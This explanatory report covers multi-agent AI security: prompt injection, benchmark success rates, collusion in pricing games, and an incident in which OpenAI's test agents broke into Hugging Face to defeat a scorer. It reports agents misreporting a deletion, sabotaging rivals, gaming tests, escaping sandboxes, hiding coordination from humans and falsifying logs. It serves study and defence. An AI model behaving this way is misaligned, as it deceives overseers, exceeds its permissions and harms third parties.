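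The possible damage was serious but indirect. An attacker could have made a malicious contribution look as if it had passed review, but a human maintainer would still have had to accept it into the code. Google declined to pay a reward for that reason, but it credited the finding and tightened the repository's settings. Pillar's second report, on 5 June, concerned a similar weakness in newly added automation, which could have exposed stored credentials. Nobody outside Google could tell how much access those credentials gave. Google judged the impact smaller than it looked because changes in the repository had to pass an internal review before reaching the final code. The affected automation was gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

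Each part of this system was defensible on its own. A project may reasonably let an agent sort public contributions and reserve a stronger agent for its own members. The pump company could make the same mistake by giving its search agent an account that the payment software treats as the purchasing manager's.

### Group decisions

The pump company might try to protect itself by having several agents vote on each new supplier. A vote helps if the agents form their views separately. Yang and colleagues list more established work challenging that assumption than on any other route an attack can take between agents.

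In some studies, one hostile member persuades honest members to accept a wrong answer. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), by Hu and colleagues, every report that misleads the group is true. A hostile agent at the pump company could mention all of an honest supplier's late deliveries and none of its punctual ones. Each statement would pass a fact check, but the honest agents would vote for the fraudster. The group could stay within the one-third limit on faulty members and still be misled, because the limit counts only faulty agents, not honest agents who share a false impression.

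The evidence is plentiful but somewhat artificial. Ten of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited used deception games or negotiation exercises, and one of the studies of this route is based on the party game Werewolf. Such studies show that language models can mislead one another. A committee of purchasing agents might be harder to mislead than the players in these games because it can check delivery records, or easier because its members have not been told to expect deception.

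### Private information and *Agents of Chaos*

Companies tend to check what leaves a system and pay less attention to what moves inside it. An agent's final answer may contain nothing confidential even though the agents have already passed the ceiling price among themselves, written it to a shared file, or given it to a tool that another firm runs. An outsider can also infer confidential information by combining several pieces it is allowed to see. If one of the pump company's agents tells a supplier how many pumps the company builds each week and another mentions how many motors are left, the supplier can work out when the company will urgently need more. Yang and colleagues list eleven established works on leakage, covering the system's design and instructions as well as users' secrets. They found little controlled evidence on subtler channels, such as what an observer could infer from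 the timing of agents' actions.

Most of this research uses invented tasks. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. The six agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, and recorded at least ten significant security breaches.

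In several cases, an agent served somebody other than its owner. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another refused to give out a Social Security number, which the researchers had invented for the test, but later disclosed it in a complete email. In a third case, an agent talking with another agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare the two. The other agent diagnosed the mistake correctly but did nothing about it, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

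In the same study, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A company recovering from an attack should therefore check that the attacker's notes are gone, rather than rely on its agents' reports.

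The test setup probably made these breaches more likely, which limits what they show about other systems. The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against letting several people share an agent or giving strangers a direct channel to one, but the researchers did both. They also let the agents use commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their setup "homebrewed". They wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to measure how often they occur. A company that follows the security advice should expect fewer failures, but the study does not show how many fewer.

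The agents in the experiment also interacted with each other less than its setting suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom used the features that would have let them work unprompted. In both email leaks, an agent disclosed information to a human, so the leaks are strong evidence that an agent may fail to identify whose interests it should protect, but weaker evidence that a secret will pass through a chain of agents.

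### Shared resources and lasting changes of goal

Agents that work separately may still depend on the same computers, budgets and message services. If a problem with one agent disrupts these shared resources, the other agents are disrupted too, even if they never read anything malicious. Yang and colleagues found only one established work with direct evidence of such an attack. In that attack, called CORBA, one agent's failure to make progress spread to others until the group stalled. Some other studies show uncooperative agents slowing a group down, but their survey counts slowness as a security failure only if one attacker's activity deprives other agents of a service they should have had.

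In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents belonging to someone else to each reply whenever the other posted. The exchange went on for about an hour, using up their owner's computing budget, before the agents ended it themselves. They spent part of that time designing a coordination system that nobody had asked for. In another test, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no end date. But when asked to watch for changes to its files, the same agent checked for about three minutes, found nothing new and stopped. In an earlier case, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be caught in an endless conversation, and later learned that a person had been prompting it every few messages.

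Shared computers can also let an attacker take over agents without sending them any messages. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. All the agents in a project ran their custom code in one environment, so an attacker with permission to edit one agent could potentially control the rest, read chat logs and steal credentials. Google fixed the flaw, a conventional software weakness, between April and June 2026. The flaw threatened control and confidentiality more than availability, so it adds little to the limited research on disruption. The pump company has reason to check what its agents share besides messages, since a diagram of which agents exchange messages would have missed this connection.

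Evidence that agents can permanently change one another's goals is also limited. In some experiments, one agent's persuasion affected another's later behaviour. Yang and colleagues count this as a security failure only if there is a stated goal, a limit on how far the agent may stray from it, and proof that interaction pushed the agent past that limit. Suppose a supplier's agent convinces a company's purchasing agent that fast delivery matters more than price. This would be a meaningful change of goal if the purchasing agent favoured fast suppliers for the rest of the year against its instructions, but not if the effect lasted for only one order. Existing studies rarely follow agents long enough to distinguish the two cases.

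### Success rates in the TAMAS benchmark

Even if the company knows that a route exists, it does not know how often an attack would get through. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer some of the most detailed figures in *TAMAS*. They built teams of four agents for each of five fields (education, law, finance, healthcare and news) and gave the teams 211 simulated tools in total. The benchmark has 300 hostile tasks, 50 for each of six kinds of attack, and 100 harmless tasks to show whether the teams can do their ordinary work. The researchers tested ten models.

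In direct injection, the attacker adds a harmful instruction to the user's request. Impersonation makes the request appear to come from someone in authority. In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in something the agents read, such as a tool's output. The other attacks come from inside the team. A single faulty agent produces wrong or disruptive output, contradicting agents give conflicting information, and colluding agents work together towards a harmful result.

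The table shows each attack's success rate as a percentage, averaged over the ten models. It covers three arrangements from AutoGen, a common framework for building such teams.

| Attack | Orchestrator assigns work | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| Impersonation | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Indirect injection | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| Single faulty agent | 44 | 47 | 47 |
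| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The highest figures are the least relevant here, because a fraudulent supplier can't write the purchasing manager's requests. A doctored quotation is an indirect injection, and those attacks succeeded half as often against teams with an orchestrator as against teams that took fixed turns. This somewhat supports the pump company's design, although Kavathekar and colleagues point out that an orchestrator is also a single point of failure.

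A low success rate did not necessarily mean that the agents had noticed anything wrong. When GPT-4o faced indirect injection under an orchestrator, 8% of the attacks succeeded and the agents refused in only 2% of cases. In the other 90%, the agents tried to complete the task and failed. Some teams also did poorly on harmless tasks. GPT-4 completed only 31% of them when its agents took fixed turns. All ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open ones, were out of date by late 2026. A more capable model might refuse more often, but it might also complete harmful tasks that these models failed, so it is hard to predict whether attacks would succeed more or less often.

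The figures for colluding agents may understate the harm. In several cases one agent completed its harmful task while the other failed, which lowered the score.

Kavathekar and colleagues also made some attacks easier than they would be in practice. For direct injection, indirect injection, the single faulty agent and colluding agents, they added a tool for the harmful action to the agents' toolkit. A real attacker would have only the tools already there, so an attack that depends on changing a supplier's bank details would fail at a company whose agents have no means of changing them. For the attacks from inside the team, the researchers rewrote the hostile agents' instructions themselves, so the results show what a hostile agent can do but not how hard it is to create one. Another AI model judged many of the outcomes, alongside automatic checks of which tools the agents had used.

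With 50 tasks for each attack, a result of 50% for a single model has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Differences between frameworks could be much larger. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 15% in one AutoGen arrangement and 91% in an arrangement from another framework, CrewAI, where it refused far more often. An assessor who borrows a figure from TAMAS should at least check that the framework and arrangement match the system being assessed. The benchmark also did not test the same attacks on a single agent with all the tools, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the danger came from using several agents.

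## Testing whether interaction adds to the danger

Suppose the pump company tests its purchasing system with 100 doctored quotations, and twelve of them lead to a payment. This result alone doesn't show whether splitting the work among four agents adds to the danger. To find out, the company has to give the same 100 quotations to one agent that runs on the same model and holds all four agents' tools and permissions. If the lone agent also makes about twelve payments, rearranging the team will achieve little. If it makes two, something about the team is making matters worse. If it makes thirty, the team is the safer design, perhaps because the orchestrator turns down requests that a lone agent would have carried out.

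### Four possible results

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways interaction can contribute to a harm. The four differ in what happens when the agents no longer affect one another.

| Result | What happens when the agents are separated | At the pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The harm stays about the same | A lone agent pays doctored invoices as often as the team does |
| Amplified | The harm still occurs, but it is rarer, spreads less, fades sooner or does less damage | A false claim fools one agent, and the shared notes carry it to the other three |
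| Created by combination | The harm disappears | Two quotations are harmless until the orchestrator merges them into one plan |
| Multi-agent by nature | The comparison makes no sense, because the harm is a relation between agents | Suppliers' agents agree on a minimum price |

The result helps the company decide where to spend its money. If the harm is inherited, the company needs a better model or tighter permissions, because its agents would have the same weakness in any arrangement. If interaction amplifies or creates the harm, the company should look at the handovers and shared notes.

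Price-fixing requires more than one agent, so an assessor has to keep several agents and change one thing about how they interact, such as whether they can exchange private messages. The single-agent baseline in the benchmark *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) has the same limit. It uses the same task format, access checks and scoring of completed work as the team tests, but has no rules on communication or data leaks, because the benchmark treats sharing information as something that happens between agents.

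### What the audit found missing

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, 21 of which dealt with harms that a single agent could also suffer. Only six of these 21 ran the single-agent comparison. The other fifteen showed that an attack worked against a team, but not whether it would have worked as well against one agent. In 36 evaluations, including some of the 21, at least some of the harms had no meaningful single-agent version. Twelve of the 36 varied the relation between the agents instead. One of these twelve, MESA, removes or masks individual connections between agents to see which ones matter for security.

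The audit also found that "attack success rate", the most common measure, has no fixed meaning. Thirteen of the evaluations calculate one, but they count different events. Suppose an attacker sends the pump company ten messages in one run, and each has an independent 10% chance of fooling an agent. The same system then has a success rate of 10% per message and about 65% per run. A rate for the whole attack also doesn't show how far failed attempts got. An attempt that the search agent ignored counts the same as one that subverted three agents and failed only at the payment.

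Detailed logs don't settle whether interaction adds to the danger either. Twenty of the evaluations record everything the agents do, but Yang and colleagues found only one, Agent-BOM, that sets out which events depended on which. A log may show that one agent read a bad quotation, another edited a note and a third made a payment, without showing that the quotation caused the payment. Someone has to replay the run without the quotation to find out. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat many of the tests, since only 18 of the 44 state exactly how many agents took part.

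### The same model alone and in an organisation

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with ordinary business tasks and mostly without an attacker. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave the same model twelve tasks, once as a single agent and once as an organisation of agents with different roles. Ten were consultancy jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. The other two were software projects: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

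The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. In the consultancy jobs, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisation scored higher than a single agent on business success but lower on ethics, by 0.48 in the consultancy jobs, 0.15 in the hospital task and 0.14 in the news task. Part of the consultancy gap arose because single agents refused more jobs and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical, without knowing which proposals came from organisations.

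The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. Rearranging the organisation made little difference across the 90 versions the researchers sampled.

The size of the ethics gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to less than 0.05 in the consultancy jobs and to 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The researchers found no general gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements and GPT-5-mini had trouble working in an organisation at all. A company that replaces its model therefore has to repeat the comparison, even if nothing else in its system has changed.

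### Changing one message at a time

Comparing one agent with a team has a weakness, because a team differs from a lone agent in several ways at once. Its members have separate roles, read different material and may have different permissions. Junru Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tried to isolate the effect of a single message between agents. (This is not the Zhu who worked with Shen.)

Each test ran until the last agent in a team, the executor, was about to act, and then froze everything the other agents had done. The executor received their real message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or nothing. It could check a required condition before acting, act without checking, or do nothing. Software then replayed its choice in two versions of the task, one where the condition held (for example, a manager had approved the payment) and one where it did not. The executor broke the rule if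 it went ahead in the second version. The table gives the results for teams of four, from 960 matched cases across four models.

| What the executor received | Broke the rule when the condition did not hold | Completed the task when the condition held |
|---|---|---|
| The real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| A neutral placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Executors that received no message often failed to do their job, and so had less opportunity to break rules. The drop from 21.4% to 1.0% is therefore weak evidence that agents should talk less. The placebo is a fairer comparison, and it still leaves a difference of about 16 percentage points.

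Almost all of that difference came from bad advice. In a follow-up with 959 cases, the message recommended acting at once in 219, and the executor broke the rule in 218 of them. It never broke the rule in the 713 cases where the message recommended checking first. When Zhu replaced those 713 messages with neutral text, the executor broke the rule 39 times, so the good advice had been preventing some violations. The bad advice came from another agent on the same model, not from an attacker, and how often it appeared varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 never gave it in 240 cases, while the other three models gave it in 25% to 34% of theirs.

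Zhu also built twelve tasks in which the executor could not check the condition until another agent told it where to look. On these tasks, the real message raised the share completed safely from 14.6% to 88.7%, and violations fell from 10% to none. The method can therefore detect a benefit as well as a harm. Because Zhu designed the tasks to have this structure, the results don't show how often real work has it.

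Teams of two broke the rule in 31.7% of cases, more often than teams of four, so danger did not simply rise with team size. A single agent that worked through the task in four passes broke it in only 0.7% of cases and completed 93.2% of the tasks when the condition held. Zhu warns against crediting this to the single-agent design, because the lone agent also saw more of the policy and received no advice. A company choosing between the two designs could still use such a result, because it only needs to know which one works better.

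All of these tasks were synthetic and ended after one choice, and only Zhu has checked that they resemble real work. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but not for predicting how often a company's agents will break its rules.

### Judging what other agents say

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) reports the widest set of experiments on groups of recent models. Two of the experiments concern trust.

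In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four sources. One source gave false reports at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict a true one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed close to 85% accuracy on the route decisions as false reports became more frequent. The accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. The four sources were scripts, so the experiment measured how easily one agent is fooled and involved no interaction between models. In Yang and colleagues' terms, a team would inherit this weakness from its members.

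The other experiment does compare groups with a single agent. Four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 rounds, while groups running on the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it used.

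None of these agents was hostile, yet the Mythos 5 groups lost some of the accuracy the model had alone, and groups running on the other models lost most of it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from discussion itself, because the lone agent also had all the facts. Giving all four agents every fact would help separate the two causes. For the pump company, the practical danger is that its search agent learns of a supplier's unpaid debts but is outvoted by the other agents, who all have the same flattering brochure.

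An easy fix for one of these problems would make the other worse. If the company tells its agents to be more sceptical, they may catch more lying suppliers, but they may also dismiss the one colleague who knows about the debts. Anthropic points out that people deal with this through reputation, courts and peer review, which agents don't yet have.

### Price collusion

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods should keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

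Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers were still connected through the prices they could all see, so cutting off their messages was not enough to rule out collusion. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition can also lead sellers to charge the same. How far prices stay above cost is stronger evidence. The pump company could run this check on real suppliers if it knew roughly what a motor costs to make.

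### Identical choices

Agents on the same model can behave alike without consulting one another. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs chose the same title for their first story. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

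Such coincidences become harmful when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent repeatedly requested that its own jobs be accepted, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

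The separation test needs adapting here because an agent working alone will probably choose the same name or tactic as before, so cutting the messages will seem to change nothing. The assessor has to count how often separate agents fail on the same case. Suppose two of the pump company's agents each check the same 1,000 invoices, and each wrongly accepts 50. If their errors were independent, they would both accept only two or three of the same bad invoices. If 40 of their errors overlap, the second agent adds little protection, even though each has an error rate of only 5%.

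Anthropic's examples show that agents can be strikingly alike, but Anthropic didn't measure the similarity in this way. It also didn't run groups of people or mixed models through the same tasks, so its statement that people would vary more is plausible but untested here. It expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

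### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the experiment closest to a self-directed attack, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks on a shared machine. Each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

Every model in the study soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised what they were doing. Some of the sabotage used malicious code that could copy itself. The agents had ordinary instructions, with no order to attack anything, and enough control over a shared machine to do damage.

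The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defined as all three agents agreeing on a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after the four hours. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

The 98% refers only to the final state and does not measure how well the agents behaved. In some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out before they agreed a truce. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can use force faster. The owners may not have wanted a truce either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find the best-performing version of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The winner of one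 contest had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

A lone agent with one of these tasks would have had no rival to sabotage, so the harm seems to come from the combination. But a simple program that kept undoing an agent's work might have provoked the same response, so replacing the rivals with such a program would be a useful control. The pump company could create a milder conflict by telling one agent to keep at least 200 motors in stock and another to limit spending on stock, without telling either about the other's instructions.

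### Counting software flaws

Interaction could also make operated agents more effective, which would make attackers who use them in groups more dangerous. Anthropic compared two ways of finding security flaws in open-source software. In one, agents worked independently, each on a part of the code that Anthropic assigned. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look in 15 projects and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on each reported flaw.

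With Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws and the group found 266, nearly thirteen times as many. Teamwork may not explain the whole difference. The group also processed 27 million tokens, against 6.5 million for the independent agents, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look.

| Method of counting | Independent agents | Coordinating group |
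|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | about 3 | about 10 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 3 | about 5 |

The lead shrinks from thirteenfold to threefold after adjusting for tokens, and to somewhat less than twofold when the comparison is also limited to the ground both methods searched. Anthropic describes the two methods as seemingly comparable at that point. The last row is a rough calculation, because "half" is an approximation and the figure of five includes tokens the group used to search elsewhere, which makes the group look slightly worse than it was.

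Even the fairer comparison changes two things at once, because the group had a forum and could also search where it liked. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of the easy flaws outside the core code without exchanging messages. Anthropic did not report such a test, so the result can't be used to tell how much the communication contributed.

Coordination may still be useful. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an attacker or defender who used both methods would have found 275. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise, and Anthropic predicts that such methods will overtake uncoordinated search. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that coordination helps more in a real attack than in a search for separate flaws. Attackers who work in parallel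 can do more before defenders respond, and agents can combine findings that would be useless separately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this when they used methods that other agents had shared. This is a reasonable argument for treating the flaw-finding result as a lower estimate, but nobody has yet supported it with a matched comparison.

Agents also coordinate worse when they depend on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in twelve hours, and the games were all poor. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided the conflicts largely by keeping to separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents set roles or a chief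 executive made little difference. An attack that needs many agents to build one complicated thing may therefore be harder than expected from the flaw-finding numbers, although models improved quickly from one generation to the next.

### One developer's models and artificial tasks

Anthropic's August experiments used only its own models, and each group ran on a single model. The results varied so much between Claude models that they can't be generalized to other developers' models. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Mythos 5 learned to cooperate by itself or whether Anthropic trained it to. If Anthropic trained it on similar conflicts, the 98% figure may be a poor guide to how it would behave in unfamiliar ones.

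In Vending-Bench Arena, a test run by Andon Labs, agents using different developers' models compete as owners of vending-machine businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It also recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal, but later moved towards it anyway. These are small numbers from a game, but they suggest that collusion like that in Anthropic's experiment is not limited to groups of identical agents.

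Most of these studies also use artificial tasks, and few involve an attacker. The only clearly hostile party in Anthropic's experiments is the lying source, which followed a script. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment with incompatible tasks, which makes that experiment harder to dismiss, but it is unknown how often such conflicts occur outside the laboratory.

Buyers of a model will find little more in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in these documents apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Opus 5. That slightly understates the record, because Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5 already included a test of multi-agent search. But the card lists that test under capabilities, as the Opus 5 card does with multi-agent orchestration, and such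 tests measure how well agents complete a task together. The pump company would still have to run its own doctored quotations through its team of agents, and then through a single agent, to learn whether the team makes a fraudulent payment more likely.

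## Investigating incidents in which agents attacked unasked

In a laboratory test, researchers know which agents are taking part and can repeat the test with one thing changed. Investigators of a real attack have only the records it left behind, and may not know at first whether a person was responsible. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, faced this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and spread through it over a weekend.

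Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but couldn't tell which model had carried them out. It might have been a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed, or an openly available one without restrictions. Either would have suggested that a human attacker was directing the agents, and the company reported the break-in to the police. Four days later it learned that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them and had not told them to attack anybody.

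When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it.

### The failed clean-up

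OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the attack back to a faulty training task. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it could not open them without internet access. It tried to get online and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but from then on they shared information through an internal system that was not meant for that purpose.

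By late June the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get online and begin leaving one another notes |
| 26 May | Agents get online without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal service; responders investigate, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
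| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and restricts access |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and within a day agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face |
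| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI staff therefore came across the agents' activity three times before the attack. The responders on 27 June identified the improvised message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board in early July, or did not realise how much the communication mattered. The company repaired the software flaw, reported it to the software's maker and let the tests resume.

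Accounts differ on why the messages came back. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, says the agents used notes left by their predecessors. But OpenAI told outside investigators that it had switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the old messages. The investigators also found that the agent that started the main new board didn't know of any other, including one that different agents had started about five hours earlier. OpenAI says it trained the July agents during the weeks when the first board existed. If so, the model had already learned the habit, and erasing the messages did not remove it.

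A later episode is closer to ESET's account. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A complete clean-up would have had to address both the leftover material and the model's behaviour.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they were the ones its attacker had used.

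### Scale and harm

Outside investigators also published a report on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on ExploitGym, about 1,200 made contact with one another and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

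The agents developed a rough division of labour. The founder of the main board, whose computing budget was running low, passed its notes to a successor with a much larger one. While that successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents also made rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own score, because the results might help the others. A few of them did so only after their peers pressed them.

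In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried. Some agents asked for permission on the message board instead. One wanted to email a real researcher about access to a dataset but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets that seemed related to test material. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. Dubach cautions against concluding from this that the agents were unable to make changes.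 One of them did alter a private repository, although the change never reached a release.

The agents also used an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI does not name, and took over an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack.

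### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most were more interested in how the test would score them. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got an answer and reject it if they had not used the intended method. They broke into another company partly to defeat this check. OpenAI was not running it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

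The investigators' evidence comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. They also note that the two motives were hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer.

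The disagreement affects which precautions would work. If agents are looking for solutions, a developer can reduce the temptation by keeping them off the internet, but that would not deter an agent looking for the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to get a good score, not to harm Hugging Face.

### How far the outside investigation reached

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove information that was not public. The agreed scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response. The investigators say that the removals were not important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.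 A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

The transcripts were so long that investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries falsified by the agents under investigation, although the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

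These problems affect some findings more than others. A check of 100 random messages suggested that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the traffic on the main board, so the figures for agents and messages are fairly reliable. Statements about motives, or about how well the agents cooperated, depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

### Five proposed causes

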